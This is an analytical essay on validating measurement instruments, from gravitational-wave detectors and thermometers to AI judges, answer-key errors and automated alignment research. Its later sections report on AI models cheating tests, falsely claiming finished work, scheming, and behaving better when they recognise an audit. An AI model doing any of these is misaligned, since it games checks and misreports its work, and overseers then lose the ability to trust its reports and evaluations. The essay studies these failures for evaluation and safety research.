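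Some of the critics had tested their detectors by giving the bar a small electrostatic pulse. They eventually persuaded Weber to do the same, and their detectors seemed at least as sensitive as his. Collins replied that such a test assumes the pulse affects the bar in nearly the same way as a gravitational wave would. One researcher objected that the pulse acts on one end of the bar while a wave acts on all of it, so he tried to calibrate his detector with the gravity of a small rotating bar. Weber also processed his signals differently from his critics. His method seemed better at finding waves, and he took this as evidence that the waves weren't short pulses. Anyone whose instrument fails a test can similarly argue that the real signal differs from the test signal.

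### Calibration, intervention and independent instruments

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, argues that scientists can have good reasons to trust an instrument even though no single reason guarantees that it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* lists these reasons. The most obvious is calibration on something already understood, such as checking that a new spectrometer reproduces the known spectrum of hydrogen. The philosopher Ian Hacking added that an instrument should show the effects of an intervention. If you inject fluid into a cell, the microscope should show the cell changing shape. Hacking also appealed to agreement between independent instruments. If ordinary, electron and acoustic microscopes all show the same dots in a cell, he argued, it would be a preposterous coincidence for such different devices to have produced the same false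 image.

Franklin also thinks physicists had ordinary scientific grounds for rejecting Weber's result. Weber once reported simultaneous signals in his own detector and another group's, but because of a mix-up over time zones, the two recordings were four hours apart. His method would probably have found coincidences between any two recordings.

Slobodan Perović, another philosopher of science, finds both accounts too simple. Franklin treats calibration as independent of the measurement that follows it. Perović argues that the two are closely intertwined at the Large Hadron Collider, because physicists calibrate the detectors while the experiment is running. He also considers Collins's circle too crude a picture of how calibration and measurement constrain each other.

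AI researchers can calibrate a judge by planting faults for it to find. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested judges of AI systems that make clinical decisions this way. The best judges reached a discrimination score of 0.81, and combining six judges raised it only to about 0.85. If 1% of real cases contained a fault, 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be genuine, rising to 63% if 5% of cases did.

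Collins's objection applies here too, because a planted fault, like an electrostatic pulse, may be easier to detect than a natural one. Failing the test is therefore stronger evidence against a judge than passing is in its favor. The researcher with the rotating bar responded sensibly by trying a second test signal with different weaknesses. For a judge, this could mean also testing it on faults that doctors found in real records.

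### How thermometers improved

Boyd's *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* describes an older dispute with a more encouraging end. In the 1660s Christiaan Huygens removed the dissolved air from some water and put a tube of it in his air pump. When he pumped out the surrounding air, this water stayed up in the tube, although ordinary water fell. Huygens took that as a sign of a good pump, but Robert Boyle suspected that the pump hadn't removed enough air. Boyle wasn't fully satisfied even after he saw the effect in London.

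More than three centuries later, Michael Nauenberg tried the experiment with a modern pump. The purged water did fall, but only at a much lower pressure than ordinary water. He concluded that the early pumps had been too weak to reach that pressure. A better instrument resolved the dispute, but how can people build a better instrument when they only have worse ones to check it against?

Measuring temperature shows how difficult this can be. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, you would plot its volume against its temperature, but measuring the temperature requires a thermometer. More generally, you want to know a quantity $X$ but can observe only $Y$. To infer $X$ from $Y$, you need the function $f$ in $X=f(Y)$, and testing $f$ seems to require knowing $X$ already. Philosophers call this the *problem of coordination*. For the company, $X$ is whether a patch works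 and $Y$ is the judge's verdict.

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang described how scientists checked thermometers without a perfect standard. They started with touch. The first instruments had no numbers, and people trusted them because the liquid rose when things felt hotter. But if you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, the water will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while the instrument gives one reading. People trusted the instrument over their hands because it matched touch in clear cases, and their hands were contradicting each other. They then used the instrument to correct touch, the standard they had first checked it against.

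Scientists numbered the scale on thermometers using events they thought always happened at the same temperature, such as the boiling of water. With these thermometers, they found that the temperature of boiling water varied with the air pressure, the vessel and the dissolved air. The temperature of the steam varied less, so they used that to mark the scale instead.

They also had to choose a fluid. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol one can agree at 0 and 100 degrees but differ by several degrees in between. In the 1840s Victor Regnault compared instruments of the same type. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, but air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different pressures, so he preferred air. Lord Kelvin's theoretical definition of temperature later let physicists correct the air thermometer as well.

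Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. Scientists adopt a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better instrument, and then use that instrument to correct the standard. Boyd similarly argues that physicists stop the regress by making tentative assumptions, which they refine when later results conflict with them.

Checking a new standard against an old one avoids the circularity of checking a gas gauge by its own readings only if the two standards can disagree and if there is some reason, other than the new instrument's own readings, to trust it when they do. Consistent readings are not enough, since a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees would pass Regnault's test perfectly.

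Instruments can also correct each other only if they don't make the same mistakes. Suppose a judge, an engineer who reads the code and a suite of tests each accept or reject the same patches. Each is right equally often on good and bad patches, and their errors are unrelated. If two of them are right with probabilities $a_1$ and $a_2$, the rate $g_{12}$ at which they agree satisfies

$$2g_{12}-1=(2a_1-1)(2a_2-1).$$

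There are three pairs and three unknown accuracies, so if all three do better than chance, the company can solve for the accuracies without knowing which patches work:

$$(2a_1-1)^2=\frac{(2g_{12}-1)(2g_{13}-1)}{2g_{23}-1}.$$

For example, the judge and the engineer agree on 86% of patches, the judge and the tests on 77%, and the engineer and the tests on 74%. The formula gives accuracies of 95% for the judge, 90% for the engineer and 80% for the tests.

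Now suppose the same confident notes mislead both the judge and the engineer. Their accuracies are the same as before, but they agree on 92% of patches. The formula now gives 99% for the judge, 93% for the engineer and 78% for the tests. Shared errors make the formula overestimate the accuracy of the two evaluators that share them and underestimate the accuracy of the third, which could have revealed those errors.

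### Twelve models against an answer key

Language models are now accurate enough to help find possible errors in the answer keys used to grade them. In a preprint dated 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. According to EconoTimes, all 12 models gave the same answer on 69 questions where the key had a different one.

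One question was about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both fall. The models all chose the option in which net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because an import isn't part of domestic output.

The key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' answer was right in 61 of them. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a third answer for the other. Six disputes are still open. A separate expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already identified 34 of the 63 errors, and Yue and Vance judged the other 29 themselves. The 34 are better evidence because the MMLU-Redux experts weren't working from a list of questions on which these models' answer differed from the key.

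How much such a vote proves depends on the test. Let $e$ be the share of keys that are wrong, $a$ the chance that all the models unite on another answer when the key is wrong, and $s$ the chance that they do so when the key is right. After a unanimous dispute, the odds that the key is wrong are

$$\frac{e\,a}{(1-e)\,s}.$$

MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys in this set, and the models unanimously disputed 34 of them, so $a$ is about 40%. Unanimity missed the other 51 errors, so it is a poor way to find all the bad keys. At most six disputes were false alarms, so $s$ is about 0.1% or less. If 2% of keys are wrong, a disputed key has about an 89% chance of being wrong, which is close to the observed rate. But on a much harder test, $a$ might be 10% and $s$ 5%. With the same 2% of keys wrong, a disputed key would then have only a 4% chance of being wrong.

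Other projects have found less impressive rates. *From Small to Large* (2026) examined 94 medical questions that all 12 of its models missed and on which at least eight of them agreed on another answer. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026), a committee of three models disagreed with the stored labels in 57 of 100 image cases, which the author then classified.

| Source | Disputed cases | Key or label judged wrong | Who decided |
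|---|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes (MMLU) | 69 | 63 | Expert review, Yue and Vance |
| *From Small to Large* | 94 | 59 | An AI audit in two stages |
| *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* | 57 | 35 | The author |

To limit circularity, the medical audit showed the auditing model only the question, options and key, and instructed a second reviewer to defend the key. But using a model to settle a dispute between models and a key is still a weak check if models share errors. Among the 57 image cases, the committee had overruled 12 correct labels by agreeing with another model's mistake.

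*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) counts a unanimous vote against the answer key as a model error, whereas another project counts it as an error in the key. When all eight candidate answers in the paper's AI panels agreed, they differed from the key in 13.4% to 22.3% of cases on three medical benchmarks and in 79.0% on a very hard benchmark. The key was presumably wrong in some of these cases.

The researchers also tested the votes without relying on another vote, by asking each question again with retrieved evidence against the panel's answer. The panel changed its answer in 14.0% to 26.5% of the cases marked wrong, but only 3.3% to 5.5% of those marked right. This suggests that a fair number of the cases marked wrong really were model errors.

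When a question is based on a source document, someone can check the answer against it. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reviewed 27 disputed answers against documents such as contracts. The documents supported the answer key in 10 cases and failed to support it, or showed that the question was invalid, in 14. One key listed user guides among the rights that a contract didn't grant, although the contract explicitly granted them. Reading the contract is a better check than asking five more models, because the models may share the same misconceptions about what it says.

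### Why models share errors

In practice, different models' errors are far from independent. If they were independent, and 12 models each got 10% of questions wrong with their errors spread evenly over three wrong options, the chance of all 12 making the same mistake on a given question would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸.

One reason models make the same mistakes is that they learn from the same documents. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) asked five models 59 questions to which an official text gave one answer before it was corrected and another afterwards. All five gave the corrected answer to six questions and the erroneous answer to three. For instance, they all said that a particular test for plastics in contact with food isn't mandatory. The EU regulation had originally implied this, but the corrected text makes the test mandatory. When models have learned the same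 error, their agreement is hardly better evidence than one model's answer.

*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) looked at three models' answers to questions about images. When two models were both marked wrong, they had chosen the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the questions. Errors in the answer key could explain some of this agreement, because two models that both answer a question correctly appear to share an error if the key is wrong.

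Key errors were not the main cause in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026). It asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates and found correlations of about 0.65 between their errors on the same questions, using measures that limit the effect of extreme values. Removing suspect keys changed little. To see what such a correlation does to a panel, let $K$ models have errors with a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair. Their average is only as precise as that of

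$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With $K=12$ and $\rho=0.65$, that is about 1.5. A panel of 12 models can still be right nearly all the time, as it was on MMLU, if each model rarely makes a mistake on that kind of question. The panel just adds much less to a single model than its size suggests.

Choosing evaluator models from different developers may not keep them from making the same mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found, contrary to expectation, that a Google Gemma model and an Alibaba Qwen model made the most similar errors of any pair, including two Qwen models of different sizes. But *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) found the strongest agreement between models from the same family. So the company should measure how often its evaluators make the same mistakes on patches that engineers have tested.

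Low agreement between judges isn't good in itself, either, since a judge that scored at random would agree least with the others. In the Touché study, judges built on a small Llama model correlated much less with the leading models than the leading models did with each other. The small judges' scores could be independent evidence or mostly noise.

### Replacing a judge

When the company installs a stronger judge, it replaces its measuring instrument. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested what happens when the judge changes but the answers stay the same. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four successive releases of the MiniMax model.

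On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, accuracy rose from 46.3% for the smallest Qwen3 judge to 67.8% for the largest. On a broader set, the smallest scored 77.9% and the largest 76.9%. Of 18 upgrades from one judge to the next, only two gave a statistically significant improvement after a correction for multiple tests, and both were from the smallest Qwen3 model to the second smallest. No judge was best on all four datasets.

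Stronger judges were still biased, though less so. Swapping the order of two answers changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen3 judge's verdicts and 11.7% to 14.7% of the MiniMax judges' verdicts. Polling several judges didn't solve the problem because, as Yang and colleagues found, errors were correlated both across repeated votes from one judge and across votes from different judges.

If version A scored 55% with the old judge and B scores 62% with the new one, the seven-point gain may come entirely from the new judge. The company has to rescore A's patches with the new judge. Even without a perfect standard, it can also find out which judge is better.

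Suppose both judges score the same 400 patches and disagree on 60. Engineers test those 60 and find the new judge right on 45 and the old one on 15. On the other 340 patches the judges are either both right or both wrong, so those patches can't affect the difference in their accuracy. The new judge is more accurate by (45 − 15)/400, or 7.5 percentage points.

The engineers don't have to be perfect. If they are wrong on 10% of patches and their mistakes are unrelated to either judge's, they will on average find the new judge right on 42 of the 60 and the old one on 18. The estimated improvement falls to 6 points but still favours the new judge. The comparison works even if the new judge is more accurate than the engineers.

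But to learn how accurate either judge is on each version, the engineers also have to test a sample of A's and B's patches on which the judges agree, because any errors the judges share will be among those patches.

### When competent people disagree

People often disagree about the labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined VQA v2, a collection of questions about pictures, with each question answered by ten people. For 13% of the questions, at most three of the ten gave the official answer. Among the questions that every model failed, the share was 53%, so many of the questions that seem hardest don't have an agreed answer.

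Some disagreements arise because several answers are correct. One person may say that a man in a picture is working and another that he is typing. An evaluator should accept both, but the search for alternatives has to be fair to every model. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, the researchers first reviewed only some models' rejected answers, then realised that this disadvantaged the other models. The 18,866 distinct answers marked wrong were too many to check by hand, so the researchers reviewed every remaining one that occurred at least six times, added the valid ones to the key and rescored all the experiments.

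The choice of reference answer can affect scores more than the choice of judge. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) uses puzzles whose writers verified the answers. Changing the judge shifted no model's score by more than 1.6 points, but changing the reference answer shifted the stronger models' scores by up to 2.8 points.

Other disagreements are mistakes, made by the human as well as the judge. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts on 30 parts of AI answers with labels the author had assigned without seeing those verdicts. The two disagreed on 12. On rereading, the author decided that five were human errors, three were the judge's errors and four were borderline, and added rules for the borderline kinds. This is a small example of epistemic iteration. The author labelled a fresh sample in the next round. This matters because anyone can reach perfect agreement on the same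 30 cases by rewriting the rules to fit them. Someone who rereads a case after seeing the judge's verdict may still defer to it.

People can also disagree because they want different things. Suppose 70% of engineers prefer detailed notes with a patch and 30% prefer short ones. Two engineers picked at random will agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A judge that always prefers detailed notes will agree with a random engineer 70% of the time, and no judge can do better. It exceeds the 58% agreement between engineers because it always sides with the majority, which doesn't require knowing more about notes than they do.

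Yang and colleagues found something similar on one of their datasets, where the best judge agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.62 and people agreed with each other at 0.56. On another dataset, people reached 0.92 and the best judge 0.75, so the judge still had clear room to improve.

When preferences differ, the company can claim that 70% of engineers prefer B's notes, but collecting more labels won't show which notes are better. To claim that B's notes are more useful, it needs a different reference standard, such as whether engineers who read them find the faults in bad patches more often.

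## Judging work that has no answer key

The company can count how many faults engineers find when they use B's notes, but checking whether B is safer than A is harder. Suppose the company wants to claim that B is less likely than A to sabotage a customer's program when nobody is watching. It can't acceptably test this by releasing B to customers and waiting for sabotage. Or B may have written a report on preventing such sabotage in the next model, and the company has no answer key to tell it whether to rely on the report. Many questions in *alignment research*, which studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, are similarly hard to check.

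### Outputs and the processes behind them

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To judge a string theory textbook, you could work through its claims or look into its peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. Most people do some of both. Carlsmith also imagines a detective who hears a detailed, consistent alibi from a suspect. The detail is good evidence only because the suspect probably couldn't have made it up. A superintelligent suspect easily could have, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

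For AI models, evidence about the process is mostly evidence about how behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. Researchers could train a model on physics problems of difficulty 1 and see whether it also solves problems of difficulty 2. The result would be some evidence about how it performs at difficulty 3, where nobody can grade the answers, but it wouldn't be conclusive even with an honest model. Researchers can discard training methods that fail at difficulty 2, but they wouldn't notice a failure at difficulty 3. Researchers can also look inside the model for signs of what it is trying to do.

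Carlsmith also sorts research by how people check it, from easiest to hardest.

| Kind of research | How people check it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | See whether an agreed measurement improved | Lowering the rate at which a model flatters users |
| Normal science | Compare hypotheses with experiments, test their predictions, check the mathematics | Finding out whether training on insecure code makes a model misbehave more widely |
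| Conceptual research | Think about it and argue | Working out how a future model might deceive its developers |

Carlsmith classifies work as conceptual research based only on how it can be checked. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because physicists could test its predictions. Philosophy and futurism do count, and people have a much weaker record of settling disagreements in those fields.

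Even in the top row, finding out whether a lower flattery score means a more honest model may take experiments or plain argument.

Carlsmith wants to automate the experimental work first and use it to learn how to check everything else better. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which aids help people notice them. But Carlsmith grants that a *safety case*, the overall argument that a model is safe enough to use, is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine the experimental results into one estimate of risk.

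### Is evaluating easier than generating?

Handing research to AI models would be much less worrying if people could check the research far more easily than do it. Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, argued that they can in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Many mathematical puzzles are hard to solve, but their solutions are easy to verify. Football fans can tell which team is winning without being able to play, and customers can compare phones they couldn't build.

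Leike's main example from research is NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Leike calls this agreement incredibly high, which seems too generous. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so 77% corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.39. The reviews do provide information for relatively little work, but agreement about which papers belong at NeurIPS doesn't establish that their claims are true.

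Leike also gives examples where checking work is harder than doing it. You can sign your name more easily than a stranger can tell whether a squiggle is your signature. Buyers can't test nutritional supplements at home, and the market is full of bad ones. He leaves open whether checking code is still easier than writing it if you can't run it, which matters if the code might be malicious.

The weaker reading of the claim is that people with AI assistance are better at checking research than at producing it. Leike cites an experiment in which people found 50% more flaws with a model's critiques than without them. The stronger reading is that people can check research well enough that they almost never accept an unsound result.

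Suppose a model writes 1,000 safety proposals, of which 10 are sound. Reviewers accept 9 of the sound proposals and about 50 (5%) of the others. They judge about 95% of the proposals correctly and spend far less time than it would take to write them, so the weaker reading holds. But only 9 of the 59 accepted proposals are sound. Rejecting a sound proposal does little harm because the model can write more, whereas accepting an unsound one could be disastrous. The weaker reading is enough if the proposal will next be tested in an experiment that could expose its flaws. If the company will act on the proposal directly, something close to the stronger reading is necessary.

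Leike replies that if evaluating research weren't easier than doing it, human research would struggle too, since nobody who solved the problem could convince anyone else. Carlsmith points out that you often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good research and not just to get your approval, while with a model you may have only the output.

### Convincing but misleading safety assessments

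In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if no model tries to sabotage it. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps establish that the next one is safe. The plan produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal.

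Some argue that assessing a model depends on tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For instance, researchers have to decide what a model's behaviour in an artificial test implies about its behaviour elsewhere, and then combine many such results. Agents that learn from these judgements will repeat the flaws, and reviewers who share them won't notice.

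Other sciences make mistakes like this and recover. Physicists believed for decades in an aether that carried light, until experiments and relativity led them to drop it. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on recovering, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

That is true of only some failures. OpenAI noticed within days that its flattering GPT‑4o update was a problem and withdrew it, so developers can learn from failures that show up in ordinary use and do limited harm. The argument applies best to a model that behaves well until it causes irreversible damage.

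Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons why errors in automated research would be harder to find than errors in human research.

**Optimization pressure.** Training on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a body of work has 80 errors that reviewers would catch and 20 that they would miss, and training removes nine tenths of the errors they would catch. The share that reviewers miss rises from 20% to 71%, but the number is still 20. The research that passes review therefore gets worse only if training also creates hidden errors, perhaps by teaching agents to present weak results persuasively. Experiments on overoptimization make this plausible, but it's unclear how often it would happen in research.

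**Alien mistakes.** An agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, revealing to the model under test what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not look for it. But a reviewer who doesn't share the agent's blind spots may find some of its mistakes unusually obvious. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another tries to find them, which would help show whether agents' mistakes are harder or easier for reviewers to catch.

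**Arguments that people can't follow** are a serious problem for aligning a superintelligence. They are less of a problem at the stage Carlsmith and Leike care about most, when AIs do research about as well as the best human researchers. A developer can also refuse to act on an argument that nobody understands, though this may mean rejecting a correct solution.

**Correlated errors.** Agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes, as will papers that share an assumption. Suppose ten papers each report that a model is safe. Each would certainly do so if it were safe, and would have a 50% chance of doing so if it were scheming. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers bring the probability of scheming down to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten is false, in which case they would all report safety regardless.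 The probability of scheming is then

$$\frac{0.1+0.9\times 0.5^{10}}{1+0.1+0.9\times 0.5^{10}}\approx 9\%.$$

Another hundred papers with the same assumption would leave it at 9%. Someone who treats the papers as independent can be badly overconfident even if none of them contains a mistake in its experiments or calculations.

This last reason seems the strongest to me̶—

it needs no assumption about how agents learn to please reviewers, and it already applies to human research. How much worse automation would make it depends on how many assumptions the agents share, which researchers could measure.

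Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT‑5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. They cite these results as evidence that models already produce faulty work. But people caught these faults, so the results are only indirect evidence about faults that nobody catches. The paper makes a good case that an assessment can be convincing but wrong, though it doesn't estimate how likely this is.

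It considers two remedies. One is to train agents on a related task that people can grade and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns to predict bad measurements. Checking whether the skill carried over also requires someone to judge the new designs, which was the original difficulty.

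The other remedy, *scalable oversight*, uses AI to help people judge, for instance by breaking a task into easier parts or having two models debate. Some parts of the task will still need judgement, such as deciding how far results from a deliberately flawed model apply to a normal one. Existing methods also have no good way to recombine probabilities that depend on each other, as in the example with ten papers. Breaking up the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

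Both remedies can be tested on questions that experts can answer but the people supervising the model can't, or on finished research that the model hasn't seen. Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his team had spent much of 2025 on hard tasks of this kind and made little progress.

### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small open models out of ten faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. These faults already had benchmarks. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying each one for about half an hour on one processor, and sharing their results.

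Benchmark scores need checking like any other score, because fallible people designed the benchmarks and AI judges grade some of them. That weakens the researchers' argument that this work is comparatively safe to automate because fixes are tested on an objective benchmark rather than judged by a person.

For each benchmark $b$, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

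$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}.$$

If the original model scores 0.4 and the trained one 0.7, the method has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. If the fractions are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.43 but the geometric mean is 0.33, and it drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. This makes it hard to get a high score by fixing only part of the problem.

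The study then checked the methods in four other ways.

| Check | Result | Explanation it makes less likely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benchmark hidden from the agents | Top method beat the untrained model on all ten faults | The gain exists only on the optimized benchmarks | Some hidden sets came from the same source as the others |
| Petri, an audit by conversation | Less misbehaviour for almost every fault and conversation length | The gain depends on a fixed question format | One AI model was both auditor and judge |
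| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | The gain on the hidden benchmark persisted | The method exploits a quirk of one small model | Whether the gain survives much further training |
| Ideas from 28 researchers | Best automated method scored higher on all seven faults compared | Any experienced researcher's first idea would do as well | Whether people would win if they could revise their ideas |

The methods could have failed on the hidden benchmark, since the improvement didn't generalize when the agents optimized only one benchmark. But the researchers also used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to test further. They rightly treat Petri as the cleaner test because it played no part in that choice.

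The comparison with people is the weakest of the four. The human researchers had up to eight hours to come up with an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the best automated method was picked from roughly 150. If all 150 were equally good, chance alone would make the top scorer look about 2.6 standard errors better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison. The results do show that the agents can find promising methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour.

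They also rejected any method that significantly reduced scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The check on following instructions was rather weak, because with only 200 prompts it would usually miss a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed, although their scores for following instructions all fell, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. If training had no effect and the results were independent, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about 1 in 1,000, so the methods probably did make the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

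A separate monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported method.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on Petri, against 72% for the released model. Because Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri score, Petri was no longer an independent check. A different audit would give better evidence of whether the two versions are similarly safe.

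### Should auditing have a number to improve?

Petri is an example of *alignment auditing*, which means investigating a model for bad behaviour or hidden goals. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes a way to measure progress in it. Researchers train a flaw into a model and see whether an AI agent can find it. They can repeat this as often as they like, so they can test whether a new tool helps the agent succeed more often. Auditing researchers would then build tools that raise the success rate on a standard set of flawed models.

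Marks thinks the lack of such a number hurts the field. Newcomers don't know what to work on, nobody can tell which approaches are working, and a few prominent people decide what counts as progress. He also says the number isn't ready. Open-ended audits had only one high-quality test model, which he estimates took 8 to 12 months of full-time work to build.

Richard Ngo objected in the comments that great science comes from new ways of understanding a subject, which nobody can score in advance. He argued that if physicists after Galileo had picked a number to improve, they would have missed most later progress, because they wouldn't have known which number to pick. He thinks bad metrics are worse than none because they lead people astray, and that junior researchers should learn to trust their own judgement.

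Marks agreed that a bad metric is worse than none, but said that this is no reason to reject a particular metric without looking at it. He added that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real.

Marks has the stronger argument on the narrow point of whether a metric is worse than none. That depends on what people would use without it, and their own judgement can be wrong too. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, describe a benchmark of machine learning research on which ratings of a method's novelty correlated at −0.06 with how well it worked. They caution that this doesn't make the ratings wrong, since novelty and effectiveness differ. But the ratings were no guide to results on that benchmark. Ngo's worry still applies if a success rate becomes the field's only goal, because nobody would then get credit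 for finding a kind of flaw that the test models lack.

The more specific objections are harder to answer. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, worried that the test models would differ too much from the dangerous ones. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so questioning them works well, but he doesn't expect it to work on the models that worry him most. Fabien Roger thought a method would usually find a given flaw either nearly every time or hardly ever, which makes building good test models more important than raising a success rate from 50% to 60%.

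Marks suggests running the auditing agents on models whose faults were discovered in real use, such as the flattering version of GPT‑4o, as a partial check. If tools that help the agents find planted flaws don't help them find these faults, the success rate is a poor measure of progress. The agents must not have read about the faults beforehand, or they could find them without any skill at auditing.

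### When a model recognises a test

An audit can also mislead because the model works out that it is in one. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate $u$ when it takes a situation to be real and at a lower rate $v$ when it takes it to be a test. It recognises a share $t$ of tests, and mistakes a share $f$ of real tasks for tests. It then misbehaves at a rate of $u-t(u-v)$ in tests and $u-f(u-v)$ in ordinary use. The tests make it look better than it is by

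$$(t-f)(u-v).$$

For example, suppose models A and B both misbehave 5% of the time when they think a task is real and never when they think it is a test. Both mistake 5% of real tasks for tests, so both misbehave 4.75% of the time in ordinary use. If A recognises 20% of tests and B recognises 80%, A misbehaves in 4% of tests and B in 1%. B looks four times as safe in testing, although it is no safer for customers.

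A high recognition rate doesn't by itself invalidate a test. A model that also mistook every real task for a test would behave the same way in both. Even if the model can tell them apart, recognition only matters if it changes the model's behaviour. So a report that a model recognised 80% of tests is hard to interpret without knowing how often it mistakes real tasks for tests and how much its behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested.

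In January 2026, *Alignment is not solved* described early signs that Anthropic's models recognise when they are being tested. While developing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that caused much of this recognition. The resulting model recognised tests much less often and also misbehaved less. Leike's best guess, based partly on methods for examining the model's internals, is that recognising tests affects the audit scores, but that the effect is minor compared with the progress his team had made.

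Leike gives no rates for either change, but the audit results improved when recognition was removed. They should have worsened if recognition had been holding misbehaviour down. However, the removed data might also have encouraged bad behaviour directly, and removing it could then have hidden a real effect of recognition. A cleaner experiment would change only whether the model believes it is in a test. Leike also says he can't speak for other companies' models.

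Training a model against an audit could make it better at recognising audits, since it can raise its score that way as well as by behaving better in general. In the August 2026 experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any solution that increased recognition. This precaution is sensible, but it relies on another evaluator to measure recognition. If that evaluator only counts how often a model mentions being in a test, a model that recognises the test without mentioning it will pass.

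## A validation worked through from claim to verdict

The company can validate its bug-fixing judge in full, because it is much easier to find out whether a patch removes a bug than whether a model would sabotage a program. Suppose it has run both versions on 10,000 bug reports from its customers' projects. The judge accepts 5,500 of A's patches and 5,850 of B's, for scores of 55.0% and 58.5%. The standard error of the difference is only 0.7 points, so luck in the choice of reports can't plausibly explain the 3.5-point gain. The company also didn't use this judge as a reward when it trained B, which removes one obvious reason to distrust the judge.

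### The claim and how it could be false

The company first settles on the exact claim that, for bug reports like those its customers file, a single patch from B is more likely than a single patch from A to fix the bug without breaking anything else. The claim doesn't specify how much more likely.

| Why the score could rise without a true gain | Check | Result that would count against the claim |
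|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts more of B's failed patches, or rejects more of A's working ones | Engineers test patches from both models blind | The judge's error rates differ between A and B |
| The judge responds to B's notes or layout | Edit the notes and leave the code alone, then break the code and leave the notes alone | Verdicts change in the first case or stay the same in the second |
| The judge misses a kind of fault that B produces more often | Give it patches of known quality, some with planted faults | It passes many of the faulty ones |
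| B saw some of the fixes in training | Use reports that customers filed after B's training ended | The gain disappears |
| The engineers and the judge make the same mistakes | Use a second evaluator with different weaknesses, such as the projects' own tests | The gain disappears or reverses |
| The scoring script is at fault | Score two runs of A against each other | A "gain" appears |

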